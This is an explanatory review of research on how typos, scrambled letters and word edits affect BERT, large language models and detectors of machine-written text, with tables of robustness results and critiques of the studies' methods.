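| Characters replaced | Five-letter words damaged | Long reviews (IMDB) | Single sentences (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
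| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 7.5% | 32% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 12.5% | 49% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 17.5% | 62% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 22.5% | 72% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The IMDB scores at high error rates are probably not a good measure of lost information. At 12.5%, about half the five-letter words are still intact, and a film review has many of them. A classifier trained on 25,000 such reviews should do much better than 0.53, which is close to guessing. Fine-tuning may have failed at these rates. The scores also seem to vary between runs, since the paper gives both 0.29 and 0.39 for sentence pairs at 20%.

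Kumar and colleagues blamed WordPiece and tried two replacements on the sentence pairs. One split the text only at spaces, and the other cut words into pieces of up to six characters. Both did worse, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 at a 10% error rate, against 0.65 for WordPiece. But the researchers did not retrain BERT from scratch, so its vocabulary lacked many of the new pieces, which were all processed as the same unknown word. Even on clean text, the two replacements reached correlations of only 0.69 and 0.73. The test shows that BERT needs the tokeniser it was built with, but not how well another tokeniser would handle typos if BERT had been trained with it.

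### Wrong letters compared with wrong words

Moradi and Samwald tested more models and more kinds of error, and this time trained the models on clean text. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet process text as subword pieces, while ELMo, an older model, builds its representation of each word from characters. The table shows how many points each model lost on average after one edit per text, first for seven kinds of character edit and then for seven kinds of word edit.

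| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 15.8 / 8.8 | 17.1 / 9.4 | 16.6 / 8.0 | 8.8 / 7.3 |
| Sentiment | 17.4 / 11.0 | 18.4 / 11.5 | 17.0 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 11.2 |
| Name recognition | 12.2 / 10.8 | 12.4 / 11.0 | 12.2 / 10.2 | 10.2 / 11.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 9.8 / 10.0 | 10.4 / 10.4 | 10.5 / 9.9 | 9.2 / 10.2 |
| Question answering | 12.2 / 8.8 | 13.4 / 10.1 | 12.4 / 7.9 | 7.8 / 7.5 |

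Moradi and Samwald conclude that the models are generally more sensitive to character edits than to word edits. The averages support this for the two classification tasks, but they combine word edits of very different severity. When BERT classified questions, repeating a word lowered its score by 1.1 points and changing the tense of a verb lowered it by 1.4. Deleting a word lowered it by 15.3 points, only slightly more than inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating a letter, which lowered it by 11.6 to 14.3. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 24.7 points.

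The deletion and synonym results come from only 200 texts per task, because people had to check that each altered text still made sense. This check was sensible because, in a separate study with 20 readers, 94% of the texts with milder edits kept their meaning, but only 39% of those with more drastic word edits still made sense and fitted their label.

When classifying question types, BERT lost 15.8 points with one character edit and only 18.3 with up to four, although the extra typos should have damaged more words. On the same task, it lost 32 points with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list, more than twice as much as with a random typo. BERT's original training data probably contained many of these misspellings, so one would expect them to do less harm than random typos. The paper explains neither of these unexpected results.

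ELMo's smaller losses fit the idea that subword pieces are part of the problem, although ELMo was also the least accurate model on clean text. Tao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving four models the same additional training in judging sentence similarity. With 10% of characters wrong, a model that reads single characters kept 70% of its clean score, while BERT and two similar models kept 49 to 55%. Missing words affected all four about equally. *TokSuite* (2025) likewise found that tokenisers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those using smaller pieces.

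### Why BERT lost more than the news classifiers

In the Reuters experiment, support vector machines lost about one percentage point when SpellMess misspelt 40% of the words. This figure cannot be compared directly with the results of Kumar and colleagues, who measured errors as a share of characters, or Moradi and Samwald, who counted edits per text. But in Kumar and colleagues' tests, BERT lost 0.09 to 0.14 in F1 at an error rate of 5% of characters, which damages far fewer than 40% of words, so the different units alone cannot explain the gap.

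Kumar and colleagues found large performance losses even when they trained and tested BERT on text with the same rate of spelling errors, so training on clean text can't explain the losses. Text length doesn't fully explain them either, because long IMDB reviews should have withstood typos better than single sentences but did worse at every error rate. However, failed fine-tuning may have caused the IMDB result.

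A typo can more easily change the classification of a one-sentence review than that of a news report, because the review may depend on a single word. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tested this on one-sentence reviews by placing typos either in the words that most affected BERT's prediction or in those that least affected it. One typo in the most important word lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while ten typos in unimportant words lowered it only to 83.9%.

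Typos in randomly chosen words also reduced accuracy, which fell to 39.3% after ten typos. This is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because the program chose each word at random but tried several typos in it and kept the most harmful one. The figures for random words therefore overstate the effect of ordinary careless typing.

Comparing tasks under the same errors gives clearer evidence. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger generative models on clean text, corrupting 20% of characters lowered their scores by 5 and 0 percentage points on news topics, but by 19 and 20 points on film-review sentiment. The news texts may also have been longer, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of task from that of length. Moradi and Samwald's results for question types show that short texts are vulnerable even when the task is not sentiment classification.

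The way BERT splits misspelled words into pieces probably adds to the loss in performance. In Khan and colleagues' customer-support messages, typos harmed a fine-tuned neural model far more than they harmed a classifier that counted words and letter sequences. Both models were trained on the same clean text and tested on the same messages with the same errors, so length and task cannot explain the difference. A word-count classifier that skips "natuee" loses some evidence. BERT loses that evidence too, but it also processes the pieces "nat", "ue" and "e", which may point to the wrong class.

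### Words with scrambled letters

People can often read words whose inner letters are out of order, an ability popularly called typoglycemia. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) examines why language models can also learn from such text, even though scrambling makes some words indistinguishable. Sperduti and Moreo alphabetized the inner letters of each word and left the first and last in place, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". In a more extreme version, they sorted all the letters.

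The British National Corpus has 1.09 million distinct word forms. The milder sorting made 1,372 of them, about 0.12%, identical to at least one other. For example, "form" and "from" both become "form". Sorting all the letters raised the number to 13,904, or 1.27%.

However, these percentages weight rare and common words equally. Multiplying the number of affected words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences for the milder version and 36 million for the extreme one. The corpus has about 100 million words, so sorting all the letters makes over a third of the running text ambiguous. "With" is among the affected words because it has the same letters as "whit".

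Context usually resolves the ambiguity. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word and compared the probabilities that BERT, without fine-tuning, gave to the possible originals. BERT preferred the right one in 96.58% of cases for the milder version and 97.01% for the extreme one. Many of these choices were easy, though. Always guessing "with" over "whit" would almost always be right, and the paper does not compare BERT with a baseline that always picks the more common word. For "spectre" and "sceptre", BERT was right only 39% of the time. The rest of each sentence was also left unscrambled, so the test measures how well intact context can restore a single scrambled word.

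They then trained three small BERT models from scratch, on clean, mildly sorted and fully sorted Wikipedia text, and tested them on eight standard language tasks. The average score was 0.712 for the clean model, 0.675 for the mildly sorted one and 0.694 for the fully sorted one. With four times as much training, the mildly sorted model reached 0.709, but the clean model got no extra training for comparison.

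These small losses are consistent with the large ones above because sorting always turns a word into the same string. A model trained on such text learns "peorsn" as the spelling of "person". But a typist may produce "preson" once and "persom" the next time, and BERT has to process each as a new string. The Reuters classifiers benefited from the same regularity when they learned that "teh" was a common form of "the".

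### Lexical and syntactic information in BERT's layers

Researchers can look for linguistic features inside BERT with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the text, such as the depth of its parse tree, from the vectors in one of BERT's layers. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) probed for 68 lexical and grammatical features, but on clean text. *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2023) probed for grammar and meaning in versions of BERT designed to protect privacy. Nobody appears to have used probes to measure how typos change the information about grammar and meaning from layer to layer.

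The closest evidence is less specific. *BERTwich* (2023) found very low similarity between correct and misspelt words in both the bottom and the top layer of BERT. This shows that misspelling changes the representation, but not what information is lost. In the scrambling study, performance dropped most on the test of whether sentences are grammatical, from 0.195 for the clean model to 0.106 for mildly sorted text and 0.072 for fully sorted text. Grammar may therefore be more fragile than meaning, but the clean model did so poorly on this test that the comparison is weak.

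A direct test would run the same probes on clean and misspelt versions of each sentence, with the clean version's features as the correct answers. It would need probes trained on clean text and probes trained on text with the same kinds of misspelling. A probe trained only on clean text could fail simply because typos had moved all the vectors. Retraining it on misspelt text would show whether the information was still there.

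### Spelling correction and noisy training

The obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before classifying the text. In *NeuSpell* (2020), a BERT-based corrector trained on random errors fixed 66.3% of misspelt words in one collection and 74.4% in another. Training on more realistic errors improved correction rates by at least 10% across NeuSpell's models.

Correctors can also damage words that were right. After correction, 3.1% and 1.8% of all words in the two collections were wrong, so the corrector damaged at most those shares. The shares are small, but one wrong word can change the label of a short review. Correction may also remove useful information. Sperduti and Moreo note in their survey that writers often lengthen a word to stress an opinion, as in "goooood", and that normalising dialect can erase traits that some tasks need.

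Adding errors to the training text recovers some of the lost accuracy. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), swapping two letters, chosen to do the most harm, cut BERT's accuracy on sentiment from 90.3% to 64.1%. Training on such attacks raised it to 69.2%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Tao and colleagues got a similarly modest gain with random errors by training BERT to match sentences with misspelt copies. At a 10% character error rate, BERT then kept 59% of its clean sentence-similarity score, up from 52%. Its performance on clean text fell only slightly.

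Changing how BERT represents words can make it more robust to misspellings. *CharacterBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. On a medical reasoning task, its F1 was within one point of BERT's on clean text but about five points higher when 40% of the words and punctuation marks in the test set were misspelt. Adding errors to the training text made both models more robust, and the character-based one still scored higher.

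Tang and colleagues tested a more radical alternative, PIXEL, which processes text as an image. A typo changes only a small part of the image and hardly affects its length. The table shows accuracy on single sentences from film reviews after training on clean text, at different settings of the typo generator.

| Typo setting | BERT | RoBERTa | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 93.9 | 85.5 |
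| 5% | 89.9 | 93.3 | 85.2 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| 20% | 84.2 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 86.1 | 82.6 |

PIXEL started almost seven points behind BERT but lost only three points at the highest setting, the only one where it overtook BERT. RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as BERT but was trained on more text, was the most accurate of the three at every setting. Moradi and Samwald had found RoBERTa slightly more sensitive to typos than BERT, so RoBERTa's advantage may depend on the version of the model or the kind of typo.

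## Typing errors and large language models

A large language model can classify texts without training for the task, because the user can describe the task in the prompt. In experiments since 2025, most models lost only a few percentage points when about one word in ten contained a typo. Some small models lost far more. Very few experiments cover recent commercial models.

### Classifying from a prompt

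In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A prompt for this task might assign a number to each of these three labels, then give the two sentences and end with the word "Label:". The model continues the text, and a program checks whether the continuation is one of the numbers, counting any other answer as an error. Alternatively, the program can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the three labels and choose the most probable one, which always produces a valid label.

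A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few labelled ones. Neither changes the model's weights, so the model's tolerance of typos has to come from its earlier training or from the prompt.

Typos can occur in the instruction, the examples or the text to be classified. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, added typos to the texts and the examples, but left the instruction and the examples' answers intact. This resembles the situation of a business that writes its prompt carefully but receives hurried messages from customers.

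### How MulTypo makes typing errors

Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layout of each language. Its typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words, so a 50-word text gets five typos at 10%. For each typo, the program does the following:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. The program then halves that word's weight, so that typos spread across the text.
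2. It picks a position in the word, never the first letter and more often a later one.
3. It replaces a letter, deletes one or swaps two (28.25% each), or inserts an extra one (15.25%).

A replacement letter comes from the key directly to the left or right of the correct one. Two letters swap places only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. Common numbers, whether written as digits or words, stay unchanged because a wrong number could change the answer to a maths problem.

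At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in sample sentences looked natural. In English, they said the typos looked natural in an average of 10 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo, compared with 4.8 out of 15 sentences with random edits. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

In English, one typo per ten words affects about 2% of characters. A typo rate of 10% of words here is therefore close to the lowest rate in Kumar and colleagues' BERT experiments, which was 2.5% of characters.

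Zhao and colleagues tested typing-error rates of 10, 40 and 70% in Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. The 18 models, all from 2024 or 2025, came from three open families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each size came with and without instruction tuning (further training in following instructions). Most prompts contained three examples.

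### Classification, reasoning and instructions

Natural language inference was the only plain classification task of the five. Qwen's accuracy on it hardly changed at 10% typos, and OLMo lost fewer than 10 points even at 70%. Two other tasks used four-option multiple-choice questions, one about passages and the other from exams. Qwen's score on the passage questions fell from over 50 to about 45 at 10% typos.

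The last two tasks were translation and grade-school maths, where the model writes out its reasoning. Qwen's maths score fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a 70% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more fragile than classification.

This conclusion depends on how one accounts for guessing. A model that guesses gets a third of the inference questions and a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, but almost none of the maths problems. The table shows scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over up to four languages. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the share of its lead over guessing that the model lost as typos rose from 10% to 70%.

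| Task | Score at 10% typos | Score at 70% typos | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 55.8 | 43.2 | 56% |
| Questions about a passage | 76.6 | 61.9 | 29% |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 31.3 | 66% |
| Maths problems | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% |

Classification lost fewer points than maths, but it lost twice as large a share of its margin over guessing. At 43%, the classifier scores only about ten points above guessing.

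Real errors may also do more harm than MulTypo's. In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried random edits and errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. At a 70% rate, the maths score was 38.8 with MulTypo and 16.4 with the Wikipedia errors. Spelling may not explain the whole gap, because some Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, and MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged.

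Typos can also occur in the instructions given to a model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used MulTypo to add typos to the prompts of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At a 70% typo rate, GPT-5.2's accuracy on English maths problems fell from 96.8% to 91.0%. On a test of instruction following, the share of replies that met every requirement fell from 78% to 53%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, since a program checks for exact requirements and a typo can garble a keyword that the reply must contain. Neither test is a classification task, but classification prompts also contain wording that must be exact, such as label names.

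People also checked whether the misspelt prompts still contained the original task. At a 10% misspelling rate, 88% of the sampled prompts kept both their meaning and their key information. This share fell to 77% at a 40% rate and 63% at a 70% rate. Many of the edits at the 70% rate are therefore not perturbations in the strict sense, because the correct answer may no longer follow from the text.

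### Model size and instruction tuning

The next table gives average scores across tasks and languages for the instruction-tuned models at a 10% typo rate. The loss in points is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Score with typos | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
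| OLMo, 1 billion | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo, 13 billion | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

In the Gemma family, the relative loss falls from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. OLMo shows the same trend, but Qwen does not. The largest Gemma model still lost almost as many points as the smallest, and its relative loss is lower mainly because its score on clean text was more than twice as high. Estimating how many more texts a model will get wrong requires the loss in points.

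Other experiments give better evidence that size helps. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without typos. Every model therefore started at 100% accuracy, which makes the relative and absolute losses the same. One typo lowered accuracy to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. However, they chose the questions on which each model gave the right answer the highest probability, and the larger models may have lost less accuracy only because they were more certain of those answers.

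Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found a similar trend in French, averaged over typos, missing accents and missing apostrophes. At the higher of two error rates, the loss fell from 1.8 points with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.7 with the 32-billion version, and from 1.3 points with the 4-billion version of Gemma 3 to 0.6 with the 27-billion version.

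Larger models are not always more robust to typos. *LANTERN* (2026) tested older Llama, Gemma and Mistral models and found that robustness did not necessarily improve with size. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models were still vulnerable to typos in Korean, where a typing error can break up a syllable block.

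Instruction tuning raised scores without making models more robust. The tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned ones. The tuned Gemma models, for example, fell from about 48 to 33 on maths at a 40% typo rate. Extra examples in the prompt did not help either. The gap between clean and misspelt text stayed nearly the same whether Zhao and colleagues gave no examples, one, three or five. The examples contained the same kind of typos, so a few misspelt examples evidently cannot replace matched training.

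### Differences between languages

These are the relative losses at a 10% typo rate, in per cent. A negative number means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
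| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Typing errors reduced performance in Hindi in all three model families. They affected Bengali most in Qwen, and Russian most in Gemma and OLMo. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models perform better on text with typing errors when the language has plenty of training data and uses the Latin alphabet. They also describe English as consistently the most robust language, but Qwen's performance fell more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic.

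The languages were not all tested on the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Greek, for instance, had no maths problems or exam questions, which may be why it looks so stable.

### Language models as classifiers in 2026

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT model and a Llama model on classifying tweets by sentiment and medical abstracts by disease, with five examples in each prompt. The article does not name the model versions, so the results cannot be tied to a model generation. For comparison, the researchers trained BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT. They added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones or deleted words, each at three levels. They describe the typo rate as a share of characters in one place and of words in another, which makes it hard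 to compare with other studies.

The article reports that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases. This total includes a question-answering task and counts each classification experiment four times, once each for accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Counting one result per experiment leaves 72. Performance improved in 5 of them, stayed stable in 35, declined in 28 and fell by more than half in 4. Results were stable or better in 15 of 24 experiments with typos but in 8 of 24 with word deletion, which also caused all four of the falls by more than half.

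On the two classification tasks, the newer models, GPT and Llama, had no clear advantage over BlueBERT. BlueBERT's scores were stable in 61% of cases, while GPT's and Llama's were stable or better in 49%.

One of the improvements involved an abstract about gallbladder cancer. Its official label was "digestive system disease", but the language model chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, for the original text. When typing errors damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the official label. Both labels are defensible, so the higher score does not mean that the model understood the text better.

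In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters changed its medical triage decision for at most 3% of patient descriptions when 20% of characters were wrong. According to the paper, this is because the descriptions contain several clues to the same decision, much as a news article repeats its topic words. But the same model changed 28% of its answers on HANS, an inference test of short sentence pairs.

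Changes in wording may be a greater problem for triage than spelling errors. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions in a more emotional or colloquial tone. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell by 10.1 percentage points from 91.7%. To check whether the rewriting had changed the correct answer, they asked physicians to judge both versions. Where most physicians gave the same advice for both, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, averaged over four kinds of rewriting.

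In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested how well 41 small models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, sorted 500 voice-assistant commands into 60 types. The commands averaged seven words. Among the 28 models that were at least moderately accurate on clean text, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points, while swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average. Converting the commands to lower case did not change any model's accuracy, probably because they were already in lower case.

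Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the most robust model in that it lost the least accuracy to typos, but it was nine points less accurate than Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean commands, when there were no typos. On misspelt commands, the two models scored almost the same, at 61.1% and 60.1%. The researchers generated the typos only once, so another random draw could reverse that order.

The evidence on large commercial models is thin and inconsistent. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors at a setting of 0.1 lowered average accuracy on four question-answering and reasoning tests by 8.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.3 points for the newer GPT-5.4. Each test had only 100 questions, so the difference between the two models means little. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at greater length before answering, it lost 14.7 points. But GPT-5.2 lost only 1.3 points on maths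 with MulTypo's errors at a 10% rate, which suggests that the choice of errors and tasks can matter as much as the model's generation. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Changed answers, confidence and memorised texts

Average accuracy can hide many changed answers, all of which matter to the people whose cases a model decides. On HANS, the small decision model's accuracy fell by 16 points, but 28% of its answers changed. The test has two labels, so every changed answer went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. About 22% of the answers must have become wrong and 6% must have become right.

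Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on seven French tasks, including review ratings and natural language inference, by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. Typos in 10% of words lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points. They were most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the model's two most probable options had been closest in probability on the clean text.

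Typing errors may also make a model's confidence misleading. When Qwen3-14B was about 46% confident, it was right 51% of the time on the original texts but only 34% of the time at the higher error rate. For Qwen3-8B, a spelling corrector recovered 0.9 of the 1.8 accuracy points lost across typos, missing accents and missing apostrophes.

Small drops in performance matter when a business accepts a model's decisions only above a confidence threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set such thresholds on clean text so that 95% of the accepted decisions should be right. Typos and mixed errors lowered the performance of the decision model Jev by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but enough of the new mistakes were among the accepted decisions to push their accuracy below 95%.

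Memorised test texts also make robustness to typos hard to measure, because many of the standard tests have been public for years. A model that has seen a question in training may recognise it despite the typos, which would make the model look more robust than it is. Or it may know the answer only when the wording is exact, which would inflate its score on the clean text and exaggerate the drop caused by typos.

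A later version of the study by Zhao and colleagues added competition maths problems from 2025 and 2026, which are less likely to be in the models' training data. Qwen3's accuracy again generally fell as the typo rate rose, and the larger versions were less affected. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the effect on maths, but the study had no equivalent check for classification.

### How a model recovers a misspelt word

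In large language models, as in BERT, a typo usually splits a word into unfamiliar pieces, yet the model often still gives the right answer. Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for this in three models from 2024, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They gave each model a definition such as "a young swan" and checked whether it produced "cygnet". They then inserted random characters into the definition's most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan".

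To separate the effect of wrong letters from that of unusual pieces, they also split correctly spelt words, for example "young" into "y" and "oung". For each neuron, a unit that computes a single value inside the network, they calculated

Δ = activity on misspelt text − the larger of (activity on clean text, activity on split text)

The "typo neurons" were the 0.5% of neurons with the highest Δ. In Gemma 2, many of them were in the early layers, which combine pieces into words. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, many were in the late layers. All three families also had many in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context. When Gemma 2 gave the right answer despite a typo, more of the typo neurons were in the early middle layers than when it failed.

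The researchers then switched these neurons off. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%. In the two larger models, too, accuracy fell at least as much on clean text as on misspelt text. The neurons therefore seem to do general language processing that the model also uses for misspelt words. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

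The pattern was similar in the attention heads, which pass information between the pieces of a text. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention widely over the context. But in the two larger Gemma 2 models, switching off these heads did less harm than switching off random ones.

The Korean study trained a small probe to use the model's internal values to detect typos in the input, and had the model reason step by step only when the probe found one.

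## Perturbed text and detectors of machine-generated writing

Detectors are classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Unlike news topics, the two classes can cover the same subjects. In HC3, a collection that several studies use, people and ChatGPT answered the same questions, so topic words are little help in telling the classes apart. A detector has to rely on differences in style. These can be small, so a perturbation that hardly affects a topic classifier may shift a stylistic feature by as much as the whole difference between the classes.

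The best detectors now make very few mistakes on unaltered text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, did about equally well. The study did not test typos or missing words, and most experiments that test them use older detectors and older machine text.

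### What detectors measure

Some detectors use word statistics, such as the type-token ratio, entropy, or how closely the word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under that law, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third one-third as often, and so on.

Others measure how predictable the text is to a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

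average log-likelihood = (1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Machine text tends to have a higher probability under a language model than human text, because the program that wrote it mostly chose probable words. DetectGPT, a 2023 method, makes small changes to a text and measures how much its probability falls. The fall is usually larger for machine text. A typo or an unusual synonym is less probable than the word it replaces and may also make the words after it less probable.

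Detectors can also draw features from sentence structure, because people and language models differ in sentence length and in how deeply they nest phrases.

### From a syntax tree to a label

In *PRDetect*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) based their detector on sentence structure because they expected rewording to change it little. A parser links each word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "There are many factors", "many" depends on "factors", while "there" and "factors" depend on "are". The program stores these links in an adjacency matrix, with a 1 where the word in the row depends on the word in the column.

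| | There | are | many | factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| factors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each word also gets a vector from RoBERTa. The matrix and the vectors go into a graph convolutional network, a neural network for linked data. Each of its two layers computes

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

H contains the word vectors, A is the adjacency matrix, and I links each word to itself. D contains the number of links per word and scales the sum so that words with many links don't dominate. W contains learned weights, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each layer mixes a word's vector with those of the words linked to it, and a final layer turns the result into a probability that a person wrote the text.

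PRDetect uses word vectors as well as syntax. A synonym often has a vector similar to the original word's, so the vectors may explain part of the detector's robustness. Li and colleagues did not test the tree without the vectors.

### Replacing adjectives

In the main test, the researchers trained PRDetect on unaltered text, then replaced 5 to 30% of the adjectives in the test texts with dictionary synonyms. The paper's introduction instead describes the rate as a share of all words, which would be a much heavier perturbation. They used two datasets, HC3 and GPT3.5-Mixed. GPT3.5-Mixed contains longer news articles, some written by journalists and some by an OpenAI model from 2022.

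The trees hardly changed. These are averages for the HC3 test texts.

| | ChatGPT, unaltered | ChatGPT, 30% replaced | People, unaltered | People, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per tree | 25.11 | 25.04 | 18.99 | 18.90 |
| Depth of nodes | 3.26 | 3.22 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| Height of tree | 6.38 | 6.29 | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The trees of ChatGPT's sentences became 0.08 levels lower, which is about 5% of the gap between ChatGPT and people.

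The next table gives accuracy in per cent. CoCo also uses a graph, but its graph links the people, places and other entities that a text mentions. The RoBERTa detector is a version OpenAI trained on text from GPT-2.

| Detector | HC3, unaltered | HC3, 5% | HC3, 30% | GPT3.5-Mixed, unaltered | GPT3.5-Mixed, 5% | GPT3.5-Mixed, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDetect | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
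| CoCo | 99.8 | 54.3 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | 93.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 | 89.3 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
| DetectGPT | 83.5 | 80.1 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 55.0 |

CoCo was the most accurate detector on unaltered text, and PRDetect was by far the most accurate on perturbed text.

The drop in CoCo's and RoBERTa's scores at the 5% rate is suspiciously large, however. ChatGPT's answers in HC3 average 179 words. If one word in fifteen is an adjective, an answer has about 12 adjectives, and a 5% rate changes fewer than one of them on average. Raising the rate to 30% then lowered CoCo's score by only one or two more points. The height of the trees also changed at 5% and no further at 30%. The replacement program may have altered something else in every text, such as the spacing around punctuation, and this may have affected some detectors more than others. The comparison may therefore exaggerate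 how much synonyms harm PRDetect's rivals.

### Sentence length and missing words

PRDetect may also have benefited from differences in text length, since ChatGPT's answers in HC3 are longer than people's. When Li and colleagues tested it on pairs of similar length, accuracy on HC3 fell from 93.4% for unaltered text to 90.2% with 30% of adjectives replaced, a loss of 3.2 points instead of 0.1. On the news articles, accuracy was about 95.5% with and without synonyms.

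Random edits to 25% of the words in HC3 were a harder test for PRDetect. Inserting or repeating words lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but random replacement lowered it from 98.5% to 79.8%, and deletion lowered it to 74.7%.

Sentence length may explain part of this pattern. Across HC3, ChatGPT's sentences average 25.3 words and punctuation marks, and people's average 20.2. Deleting a quarter of ChatGPT's words leaves about 19 per sentence, fewer than in people's unaltered sentences. Inserting words into ChatGPT's sentences widens the original difference. But insertions would also make people's sentences as long as ChatGPT's, and the paper does not make clear whether the researchers altered the human texts in this test. Random replacement doesn't change sentence length, so damaged grammar or changed word vectors must account for that loss.

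Deletion harms some detectors less. *LLMDet* (2023) reports that its detector, which is based on word predictability, was highly robust in tests that deleted 10, 30 and 50% of the words.

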